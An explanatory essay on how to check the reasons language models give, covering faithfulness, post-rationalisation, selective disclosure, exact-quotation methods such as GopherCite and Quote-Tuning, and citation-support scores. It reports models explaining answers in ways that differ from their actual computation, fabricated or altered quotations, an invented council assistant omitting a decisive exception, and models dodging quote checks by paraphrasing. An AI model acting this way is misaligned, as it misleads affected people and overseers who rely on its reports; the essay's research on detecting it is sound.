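# Checking the reasons language models give: verified quotation, audit trails and their limits

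## What a rationale claims, and four ways to check it

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People ask these programs about medicine, law and public services, and the reply usually contains reasons as well as an answer, sometimes with a quotation from a rulebook or a study. A *rationale* is the reasons a model states for an answer or decision. If those reasons are reliable, a reader can use them to judge the answer without redoing the work.

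Two tools can help check a rationale. Software can match a quotation to the text of a named source, which makes it a *verified quote*. An organisation can also keep an *audit trail*, a dated record of events and decisions, and open it to the people affected. The tools come from separate literatures, and no established definition covers both. What either can establish depends on what the rationale claims. Most rationales make several claims: that certain words appear in a source, that those words settle the matter, that the model answered as it did because of them, and (tacitly) that nothing else important bears on the question.

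### How a model writes an answer and its reasons

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, as *LLM-FACETS* (2026) defines it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the procedure in a single line. Call the user's input S₀ and the model M. In each cycle the model reads the whole text so far, Sₖ, and adds one token to the end of it:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

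The sign ⊕ stands for joining two pieces of text. Only the growing text passes from one cycle to the next, and the model redoes its internal calculations from that text every time. It generates both the answer and the reasons this way. No separate part of the program monitors the calculation and reports on it.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would do several sums mentally before writing anything. An outsider could read every word on the board and still miss most of the work. Another example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence found in counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the earlier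 numbers to reach 42, yet few people would say the list explains how it got there. These conceptual examples show that text can help to produce an answer without describing how, but they don't show how often that happens.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One path in the model computed a rough estimate of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such help. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the picture of two paths is incomplete. Even so, the model apparently didn't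 use the schoolbook method, although its explanation was correct arithmetic and easy to follow.

Researchers call a rationale *faithful* when it reports what led the model to its answer, and *plausible* when it convinces a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computation behind the output. Because language models are especially good at producing fluent text, fluency is poor evidence that a rationale is faithful.

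The position of the reasons in the text also matters, because a token can affect only the tokens that come after it. A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer, as working towards it. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, gives the usual notation. For an input x, a chain of thought t and an answer y,

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

The model first samples a chain of thought given the input, then samples an answer given both. The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but it may not. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that small models' answers were often settled before the chain of thought began.

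A rationale addressed to the reader often comes after the answer. One of the prompts in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) asks for a short answer copied from the supplied passage, then one to three sentences on why it follows. Those sentences cannot have caused the answer above them, though they may still describe its cause correctly. Asking for the rationale first can change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that doing so altered between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices in a housing experiment. A system can also produce long working, then an answer and an explanation for the customer, and nothing in the procedure forces the explanation to agree with the working.

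### Justification and explanation

A *justification* gives reasons to accept an answer, while an *explanation* here means an account of what caused the answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes much the same distinction, in which a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe how anyone reached it.

Philosophers make a parallel distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor might do so because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites child obesity in her speech, she gives a sound justification for the tax but a false explanation of why she introduced it. The distinction applies to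 a model even if it has no motives, as long as some inputs changed its output and others did not. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) accordingly says that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result.

A good justification can be enough for the person affected by a single decision, but it doesn't show whether the system will decide later cases correctly. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), someone who gives a reason for a legal decision typically appeals to a rule broader than the decision itself, and a reader can test that appeal without knowing anything about the decider's mental processes. If the rule exists and covers the case, the decision stands. But a council or a hospital uses the same system for many cases. If the system refuses people for the wrong reason, even when refusal is correct, it will sooner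 or later refuse someone it should have accepted.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing account may serve better than the true cause. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) describes the resulting risk as a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator. Wang is writing about models that explain human decisions, and notes that people also give convincing reasons for their choices, even when an experimenter has secretly switched the outcomes. One of Wang's tests, in which a narrator sees only the finished answer and is asked for reasons, also works well for a model's account of its own answers. If the narrator's reasons are as good as the original rationale, the quality of the original isn't evidence about what produced the answer.

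### Four checks

Each of the claims packed into a rationale calls for its own check.

- **Quotation:** do the quoted words appear in the named source?
- **Support:** does the passage give sufficient ground for accepting the claim?
- **Faithfulness:** did the stated reason lead the model to its answer?
- **Omission:** did the rationale leave out anything that would change the reader's judgement?

This is a working division, not a standard one. The nearest published list is in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which studies systems that retrieve documents and cite them. The paper illustrates the difference between support and faithfulness with a user who asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the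 nightlife document has failed on support. A model that cites the other document may have taken the answer from it, or may have already learned the answer in training and looked for a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalisation*, which means settling on an answer first and then attaching a reason or citation that fits it.

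Their definition counts a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and caused the model to make it. For rationales, it is more useful to treat these two properties separately. A model can misread a passage, base its answer on the misreading, and correctly report that it relied on that passage. The rationale is then faithful even though the answer is wrong.

A check must also be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for testing any explanation, and adds that the test must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. Comparing a quotation with a document that already existed is therefore a good check, while asking a model to confirm its own rationale is a poor one, because the confirmation is more text from the same source.

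### An invented case: the residence rule

In this invented example, a council makes grants towards heating costs and uses an assistant built on a language model to decide applications. Paragraph 4 of the scheme's rules reads: "An applicant must have lived in the district for at least 12 months." Paragraph 6 reads: "Paragraph 4 does not apply to a person who moved to the district to care for a disabled relative." A woman states on her application that she moved to the district seven months ago to look after her disabled father. The assistant refuses the grant, quoting paragraph 4 word for word in its letter and noting that she has lived in the district for only seven months.

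The quotation check is quick. Software searches the rules for the quoted sentence and finds it, character for character. The letter passes.

The result of the support check depends on which claim the checker tests. Paragraph 4 supports the claim that the scheme has a 12-month rule and, together with the form, the claim that she falls short of 12 months. The letter's conclusion, that she cannot have the grant, goes further. A checker who receives only paragraph 4, the form and the conclusion will probably pass it, because the passage looks sufficient, but a checker who receives the complete rules will not. The verdict therefore depends on who chose the passage, which in this case was the assistant.

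The letter alone cannot show whether it is faithful. The assistant may have refused because of paragraph 4, with paragraph 6 never affecting the output, or it may have refused because of something else on the form, such as her postcode, and added paragraph 4 afterwards as a presentable reason. The letter would be the same in either case. The council could change only the length of residence, from seven months to thirty, and run the application again. If the assistant still refuses, the refusal did not depend on the seven months. If it approves, length of residence did matter, but the Berlin problem remains, because the model may have learned 12-month rules from its training data and then found paragraph 4 to match.

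The letter fails the omission check because it leaves out paragraph 6, which covers the applicant and would lead a reader to reverse the decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, a reason can favour an action as far as it goes, while another reason outweighs or otherwise defeats it. A joke's humour is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause someone may be a stronger reason not to. Paragraph 6 doesn't need to outweigh paragraph 4, because it exempts this applicant from the rule altogether, so quoting paragraph 4 more exactly would not help her.

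To check the quotation, someone needed only the quoted sentence and the document it came from. To find the omission, they had to read the rules the letter did not quote and notice an exception that applied to a daughter caring for her father. That is easy when the rules fit on one page, but much harder when the exception is in a separate guidance note that nobody thought to give the checker.

### Invented content, invented reasons and omission

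Writers use *hallucinated rationale* for two different faults. The first is invented content. The council's letter would have this fault if it had quoted a paragraph 19 from rules that end at paragraph 12. Wallat and colleagues mention that early versions of ChatGPT produced non-existent articles, complete with titles and authors. The second is an invented reason, where everything stated is true but did not produce the answer. The model that described carrying the 1 is an example, and so is the council's letter if the postcode decided the matter. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) warns that a text generator can hallucinate a rationale that differs from the system's decision, which is close to this second fault.

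Now suppose that the assistant really did answer on the strength of paragraph 4. The letter then contains no invented content and no invented reason, and the applicant is no better off. Its fault is *selective disclosure*, meaning accurate evidence given while omitting evidence that would change the reader's judgement. (In the field of digital credentials the same phrase means something unrelated and benign, revealing only chosen fields of a document, such as an age without an address.)

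Every explanation selects, so selection by itself cannot be the fault. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* points out that an event has many causes, that the listener cares about only a few of them, and that the speaker picks fewer still. It also reports that people ask why one outcome happened rather than another. This contrast helps to determine what a rationale may leave out. The applicant wants to know why the council refused her rather than paid her. The letter can omit the date the scheme opened, which has no bearing on that question, but not paragraph 6, which is the whole difference between the two outcomes.

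The definition also doesn't require anyone to have meant to mislead. Mei and colleagues ask that disclosure be true, "as comprehensive as necessary", and free of intent to deceive. The letter can fail the second requirement without anyone at the council intending to deceive. It would even do well on what Wallat and colleagues call comprehensiveness, which is whether citations cover the key points *in the answer*, because it cites a rule for the only point it makes.

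### What "guarantee" and "at scale" mean

A *guarantee* is a stated property that holds under stated assumptions. A good average score is not a guarantee. A tool that judges 98 in 100 rationales correctly may be worth buying, but the applicant can't tell from that score whether the tool misjudged the rationale in her letter.

A guarantee can be genuine and still cover less than a reader expects. *TRUST* (2025), a proposal for decentralised auditing of model reasoning, proves that under certain statistical and economic conditions its system reaches a target level of audit safety while honest participants profit and malicious ones lose. *RAudit* (2026), another auditing protocol, formally guarantees bounded correction and termination, which means roughly that the procedure's corrections stay within limits and the procedure stops. Neither property ensures that the audited answer is right. In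 its experiments, *RAudit* identified 51 cause-and-effect cases in which models kept producing well-formed reasoning and the wrong answer under every intervention tried.

This literature has no agreed definition of *at scale*. Here it means across all the rationales a working system issues, when there are too many for a person to examine each one. Matching a quotation to a stored document meets that standard, since a computer can do it in a fraction of a second. Anthropic's tracing did not, because its researchers needed a few hours of effort to understand what they saw, even on prompts of only tens of words.

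## How a quotation can be made exact

A computer can check a quotation against its source almost instantly, yet assistants in daily use have often given readers quotations that don't match their sources. One of the largest counts of these errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In the 1,053 replies that contained direct quotations, they checked the wording against the cited source and checked who had said it. They found significant problems in 12% of those replies. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%, and Copilot the lowest, at 4%.

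Those percentages are shares of replies, so a reply with one bad quotation among five counts once. An earlier BBC study counted individual quotations and found that 13% of those that assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article, Nieman Lab reported. Because the units differ, the figures can't be compared over time.

Some of the quotations were made up. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity quoted a city council statement that the BBC could not find anywhere. Others were paraphrases inside quotation marks. The union leader Sharon Graham had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The meaning barely changes, so a reader has little reason to be suspicious. Another reply did change the meaning, quoting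 a statement that the criteria for joining the European Union "remain unmet" where the European Parliament had said they "are not up for negotiation".

Courts see the same fault. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material above 2,000 worldwide, based on the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records false quotations separately from invented cases. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports about 500 false quotations, when the database held some 1,800 cases. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. The count of decisions is also too low because, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points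 out, many errors escape notice, judges don't mention every error they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search.

Asking a model to correct fabricated quotations is a bad fix if nobody checks the result. In one of these cases, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them.

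Newer models copy much better when they are given the right text and told to quote it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections from four clinical guidelines, 222 synthetic questions, and an instruction to follow each claim with a short quotation copied from the text. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Most people don't use a news assistant this way, and even a perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee that every future quotation will be exact. A guarantee requires software that either rejects every inexact quotation or makes it impossible for the model to write one.

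### Matching after the model has written

The simplest method is to let the model write freely and check the result.

1. The developer tells the model to put each quotation, and the name of its source, in a fixed format.
2. Software finds the quotation in the reply and opens its own stored copy of the source.
3. It *normalises* both texts, which means removing differences that the developer considers trivial, such as line breaks or curly quotation marks.
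4. It searches the source for the quoted string. If the search fails, the software can delete the quotation, label it as unverified, or run the model again.

Developers disagree about which differences from the source are trivial. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept quotations that match the source character for character, but also those that differ in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, and those with an ellipsis in the middle.

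This method needs only the finished text, so it works with any model, including one that a customer can reach only through a company's website. But it checks only what the writer marks as a quotation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief and left the false statements of law in place. A string matcher would have caught the fabricated quotations in the original brief but would have had nothing to check in the revised one. A model that runs again after a failed match could avoid the check in the same way, by paraphrasing. The developer can prevent this by requiring a quotation for every factual claim, but the software then also has to recognise factual claims.

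### Allowing only words from the source

*Constrained decoding* intervenes while the model is still writing. Before a model adds a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Inside a quotation, software can set the probability of a token to zero if adding it would produce a string that the source does not contain. Let q be the quotation so far, t a possible next token and D the source. The new probability is

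p′(t | q) = p(t | q) / Z if q ⊕ t occurs in D, and 0 if it does not.

Z is the total probability of the permitted options, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1 again. The mark that closes the quotation is always permitted.

Suppose the council's assistant is quoting paragraph 4 and has written "An applicant must have lived in the district for at least". The model might give its highest probability to "six", perhaps because many schemes in its training data have a six-month rule. The council's rules continue with "12", so the assistant can only write "12" or end the quotation there, however high the probability of "six".

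However, allowing a quotation to stop anywhere is a weakness. An assistant quoting paragraph 6 could stop after "Paragraph 4 does not apply to a person who moved to the district" and leave out the condition about caring for a disabled relative. Every quoted character would be genuine, but the rule would appear to exempt everyone who had ever moved there.

The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens. The company that runs the model has that control, but its customers often don't.

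### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from the AI company DeepMind that used constrained decoding. GopherCite was a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper is old for the field, but it reports the design and its failures in unusual detail.

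GopherCite wrote every reply as a claim, followed by a document title in round brackets and a quotation in square brackets, with percent signs marking where each part began and ended. A small program tracked which part the model was writing. The claim could contain any token, but the title had to exactly match the title of one of the documents supplied to the model, and the quotation had to be a continuous string from those documents.

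To answer a question, the system sent it to Google Search and gave the model text from the top results. The model wrote up to 64 candidate replies, each based on one of those results. A second, smaller model called a *reward model* scored the candidates, and the user received the highest-scoring one. Menick and colleagues had trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons between two replies. People chose the better reply in most of them, but the researchers generated 5,817 automatically from a fact-checking dataset and used its labels to determine the better reply. In some versions, they also used the reward model's scores to train GopherCite through *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

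Menick and colleagues first taught the model the format by training it on replies that human raters had approved. After only 60 training steps, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on new questions without the constraint. The constraint was meant to handle the other quarter, but it was a prototype, and they still had to add a penalty during reinforcement learning for replies with a wrong title, an empty or very short quotation, or a quotation that did not match the source. The check for a match ignored capitalization.

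Raters judged each reply on two points. A *plausible* answer was a reasonable response to the question, and a *supported* answer came with evidence sufficient to convince the rater that all of it was true. The researchers used two sets of questions:

- **Natural Questions** consists of real Google searches, usually with short answers. The best version of GopherCite gave a plausible and supported reply to 80% of 115 questions. Answers and evidence that people had selected scored 83.5%.
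- **Explain Like I'm Five** comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version scored 67% on 121 questions.

With so few questions, the margins of error were six or seven percentage points either way at 90% confidence. The researchers had also filtered both sets. For example, they kept a Reddit question only if its top-rated answer contained a link, which favours questions that a web page can answer.

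Some of the comparison systems show how little exact quotation contributed to these scores. One paired the correct answer to each Natural Questions item with a random sentence quoted exactly from the right Wikipedia article, and raters approved 3.5% of the pairs. On the Reddit questions, the original Gopher wrote its own answers and quotations under the constraint after seeing only a few examples, and scored 20.7%. A rival system, which wrote an answer first and then used a simple measure of word overlap to find the passage most like it, scored 42.1%. The two systems also worded their answers differently, so the gap isn't entirely due to the evidence. Still, the gains in usefulness came from training on human judgements and choosing among many candidates, not from the constraint.

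GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its answer below a minimum set by the researchers. When it attempted 70% of the questions and declined the rest, the share of its answers that were plausible and supported rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on the Reddit set.

The system made no such gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit popular falsehoods from people and models. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's replies plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative, compared with 21.2% for plain Gopher. On truthfulness alone, GopherCite scored lower than Gopher, 22.4% against 31.0%. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the format, which requires a quotation. If no web page states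 that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

Two features of GopherCite's design limit what its quotations can show. One is the order of writing, which the paper expresses as

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

The model produced the answer first and then selected a quotation to go with it. The quoted passage may still have influenced the answer, because the model had the documents available throughout, but the format gives no evidence that it did. The quotation may therefore be a post-rationalisation, and Menick and colleagues say that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation reflects the model's reason for the claim.

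The other feature is that the reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but never the full document. The researchers chose this so that the reward model would have the same information as the human raters and users. It therefore could not penalise a quotation for leaving out the next paragraph. If the council had trained its assistant this way, a refusal that quoted paragraph 4 would have scored well, and omitting paragraph 6 would not have lowered the score. This training rewards the most convincing excerpt, which may not be the most representative one. Menick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picked evidence and suggest having a second model search for quotations against the claim.

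### Letting software insert the text

With *pointers*, the model names a location in the source and software copies the words from there. The developer first divides the source into labelled pieces, such as numbered sentences. The model reads the pieces with their labels and writes a claim followed by a label. Software looks up the label in the stored source and inserts that piece, unchanged, into the reply. If the label doesn't exist, the lookup fails and the software can reject the reply. If the label exists but is the wrong one, the reader gets an exact quotation that doesn't support the claim.

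LongCite, one of the systems that Zhang, Chen and colleagues review, trains models to cite numbered sentences in this way. Anthropic sells a similar feature, called Citations, to developers who build on Claude. It splits a document into sentences and returns each claim with the location and text of the passages cited for it. Anthropic guarantees that the locations are valid, but not that the passages support the claim.

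Pointers can also stand in for single facts. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed SymGen, a method for data in tables and similar formats. The model writes the name of the field that holds a number instead of the number itself. Software then fills in the value, and the reader can see which field it came from. In a user study, these links sped up checking by about 20%, though faster checking doesn't necessarily mean that readers catch more errors.

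A quotation is guaranteed to be exact only if software makes the final copy. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that connecting a model to a database of publications does not stop false references, because the model may corrupt the records while processing the search results. Similarly, if a search tool finds the right sentence but the model retypes it, the guarantee is lost. Nor does the guarantee cover the model's paraphrases. The software can insert paragraph 4 correctly and the model can still paraphrase it badly in the next line.

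The size of the pieces matters too. If each piece is a sentence, the model can't cut off the second half of paragraph 6, as it could under constrained decoding. But a sentence that begins with "This" or "However" may make little sense alone. Using whole pages solves that problem, but the reader has to search for the relevant line again.

### Training a model to quote from memory

The methods so far need a source document at hand. But models also learn many passages during *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training, when they process huge amounts of text. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) tried to make models repeat more of that text word for word. Their method, Quote-Tuning, rewards a model for using strings that appear in a trusted collection, here Wikipedia.

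The first requirement is a fast way to test whether a string appears in millions of articles. They used a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, software runs it through several *hash functions*, which are formulas that turn any text into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string later, it calculates the same positions. If any of the bits is still 0, the string was never stored. If they are all 1, the string is probably there, but other strings may have set those bits between them. For a row of m bits, n stored strings and k hash functions, the chance of such a false match is roughly

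(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

A longer row makes false matches rarer but does not eliminate them, so the filter is fully reliable only when it reports that a string is absent.

The test runs on strings of 25 characters, about five words. The score for a reply x against a collection C, which the researchers call QUIP, is

QUIP(x) = (25-character strings in x that occur in C) / (all 25-character strings in x).

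The strings overlap, each starting one character after the last. A reply copied entirely from Wikipedia would score close to 100%.

Quote-Tuning turns this score into a preference without asking people anything. For each question, the model writes several replies, and software ranks them by QUIP. It then selects two replies whose scores differ by more than a set amount and whose lengths are similar. The limit on length stops the model from learning that longer replies win. If no two replies qualify, the software discards the question. Otherwise the reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one, y_w, and the other becomes the rejected one, y_l. A standard method called *direct preference optimisation* then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

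L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] ),

averaged over all the pairs. In this formula x is the question, π₀ is the model before tuning, π is the model being tuned, and β is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable, and the rejected one less so, compared with the original model.

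The researchers used 20,000 training questions from Natural Questions. On new questions from the same set, the QUIP score of Llama 2, a small model from Meta, rose from 34.9% to 54.5%, a relative increase of 56%. Asking the untuned model to rely on Wikipedia raised the score to only 36.2%, while choosing the best of 32 of its replies raised it to 50.4%. The tuned model's score also rose on the Reddit questions, from 26.8% to 41.4%. Three other models gained between about 30% and 50%. Zhang, Marone and colleagues report a largest increase of 130% across their experiments. They also report better scores on TruthfulQA, where GopherCite had not improved, and credit the quality of the collection the model quotes from.

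These figures measure how much a model quotes, but none of the quotations is guaranteed to be exact. Nearly half the strings in the tuned Llama's replies still had no match, and the replies have no quotation marks, so a reader needs the software to highlight the copied parts. A high score can also hide an important error. A sentence of 200 characters contains 176 overlapping strings, and changing one digit in the middle breaks 25 of them. The sentence still scores 86%, even if that digit was the dose of a drug. Because each string is tested separately, a sentence could in principle score 100% by joining fragments from different articles.

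OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction. It takes a reply that a model has written, finds long stretches that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the reader the documents containing them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. It needs access to the training data, so it works for OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes that data, but outsiders could not run it on most commercial models. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the match can't show which of them, if any, led the model to write it.

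### What a match establishes

Let q be a quotation, D the stored copy of the named source, and N the normalisation. An ordinary match establishes that

N(q) is a continuous part of N(D).

In words, the quotation appears unbroken in the copy the software searched, once the software has removed the differences it treats as trivial. Checking for this rules out most invented quotations and most paraphrases in quotation marks. It would have caught Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's words. How much more a reader can conclude depends on N, D and what surrounds the quotation in the source.

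Some software deletes punctuation before matching, since models often change a comma or a dash. This can hide changes in meaning. Without its commas, "The applicant, says the council, is dishonest" becomes "The applicant says the council is dishonest", which accuses the other party. In a medical text, deleting the decimal point turns 1.5 mg into 15 mg. A developer could keep the punctuation in numbers and ignore only spacing and typography. It is safer still to use the match only to find the passage, and then show the reader the source's text instead of the model's.

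Software usually checks a shortened quotation by splitting it at the ellipsis and looking for the pieces in order. A model could drop the word "not" from paragraph 6 of the council's rules and quote it as "Paragraph 4 does […] apply to a person who moved to the district". This quotation would pass because both pieces are in the source in the right order, even though it reverses the rule. Limiting the length of the gap would not help, because the gap is only one word long. The software could show the omitted words or reject all ellipses, but rejecting them would also exclude harmless cuts. For instance, one of the examples that Menick and colleagues wrote to teach Gopher its format joins "The balance sheet" from one sentence to "best demonstrates the basic accounting equation" from a later one, whose subject is "This statement". That cut preserves the meaning, but a string matcher cannot distinguish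 it from the harmful one.

Software that extracts text from a document often flattens its tables into a single line. Suppose the council requires 12 months' residence from applicants under 65 and 6 months from those aged 65 and over. If the software reads the table column by column, the stored text becomes "Under 65 65 and over 12 months 6 months". An exact-match check would then accept the false quotation "65 and over 12 months" and reject the true one, "65 and over 6 months". Pointers handle tables better if each one specifies a row and a column, as a symbolic reference can.

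An exact quotation can mislead when the source is quoting a view it rejects. A council's guidance note might say, "Some applicants believe that carers must also wait 12 months. This is wrong." A model can quote "carers must also wait 12 months" exactly, and the match won't show that the council was correcting a mistake. A model can also name the wrong speaker. In a reply that the EBU describes, ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States, to Volodymyr Zelensky. The words were accurate, but the cited article attributed them to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Software can store the speaker's name when a document gives it in a consistent form, as many transcripts do, and it can display the paragraph around the quotation. But no fixed amount of context is always enough, because a court may set out the losing side's argument for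 several pages before rejecting it.

A quotation that matches one version of a document may not match a later one. Suppose the council cuts the residence requirement from 12 months to 6 in June. A letter sent in May that quotes the old rule was accurate, but it fails a check against the council's web page in July. A letter written in July from an old stored copy passes the assistant's own check but misstates the current rule. A verified quote therefore needs a record of which version the software searched and when, along with a saved copy that others can inspect. The record still can't show that the version was the right one to use, because an exact quotation from an outdated article would also match. When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, for example, it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

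## Whether the quoted passage supports the claim

A passage can fully support a claim and still be wrong. Suppose a residents' newsletter misprints the council's residence rule as 24 months. An exact quotation from the newsletter would then support the false claim that applicants need 24 months of residence. Checking whether the passage supports the claim can't catch this error, so someone also has to check whether the source is reliable.

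A true claim can also have a citation that doesn't support it, such as the answer "Berlin" citing the document about nightlife. That document was relevant because it was about the right city, but it is much easier to cite a relevant document than one that supports the claim.

### Scoring support

People can judge whether a passage supports a claim by reading them together, as GopherCite's raters did. Because this is slow, researchers often use an *entailment model*, a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another. Its output φ(P, s) is 1 if it classifies passage P as implying sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

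Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built two scores on this function for a benchmark called ALCE. A system answers a question and may cite up to three passages of 100 words after each sentence. Let Cᵢ be the passages cited for sentence sᵢ, joined into one text. The *citation recall* of the sentence is

recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

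The score for the whole answer is the average over its sentences. *Citation precision* looks at each citation c separately, and penalises those that do no work. ALCE calls a citation irrelevant if

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1,

that is, if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations manage without it. Then

precision(c) = 1 if recall(sᵢ) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise,

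averaged over all the citations in the answer.

Suppose the council's assistant answers a question about the scheme in three sentences with four citations. Paragraph 2 of the rules says only that the council makes grants towards heating costs, and paragraph 9 says where to send the form.

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants must have lived in the district for at least 12 months. | Paragraphs 4 and 9 | 1 | Paragraph 4: 1; paragraph 9: 0 |
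| Paragraph 4 does not apply to a person who moved to the district to care for a disabled relative. | Paragraph 6 | 1 | 1 |
| The grant is £300 a year. | Paragraph 2 | 0 | 0 |

Citation recall is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 67%. Citation precision is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%. Paragraph 9 scores 0 because paragraph 4 supports the sentence on its own. Paragraph 2 scores 0 because the sentence about £300 has no support at all, although the formula doesn't class the paragraph as "irrelevant", since no other citation supports that sentence.

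Under this formula, a citation that supports only part of a sentence scores 0 if another citation supports all of it. Suppose a sentence gives both the 12-month rule and the exception for carers, and cites a guidance note that sets out both and paragraph 6, which sets out only one. Paragraph 6 scores 0, although most readers would be glad to have it. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real answer in which this happened. The scores are also easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect marks by copying out the top search result and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores answers for fluency and correctness.

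In these now dated results, each model had five retrieved passages to work from. On questions from the Reddit forum also used to test GopherCite, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 51.1% and GPT-4 reached 44.0%. The researchers also had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used software to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Those answers were more correct, containing 18.6% of the points in the reference answers rather than 12.0%, but they were far less well supported, with citation recall falling to 15.5%.

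### Search assistants and research agents

Invented sources are no longer the main problem in assistants that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1–2% of their citations were hallucinated, but a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*, using questions drawn from a set of 130 that call for extensive research. Software split each model's reports into sentences, matched the sentences to links and fetched the linked pages. A judge model then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The share of citations that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude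 Opus 4.5.

Factual accuracy fell with more searching. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the factual score of GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 80% to 58%. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92%, so checking only those would not have revealed the decline.

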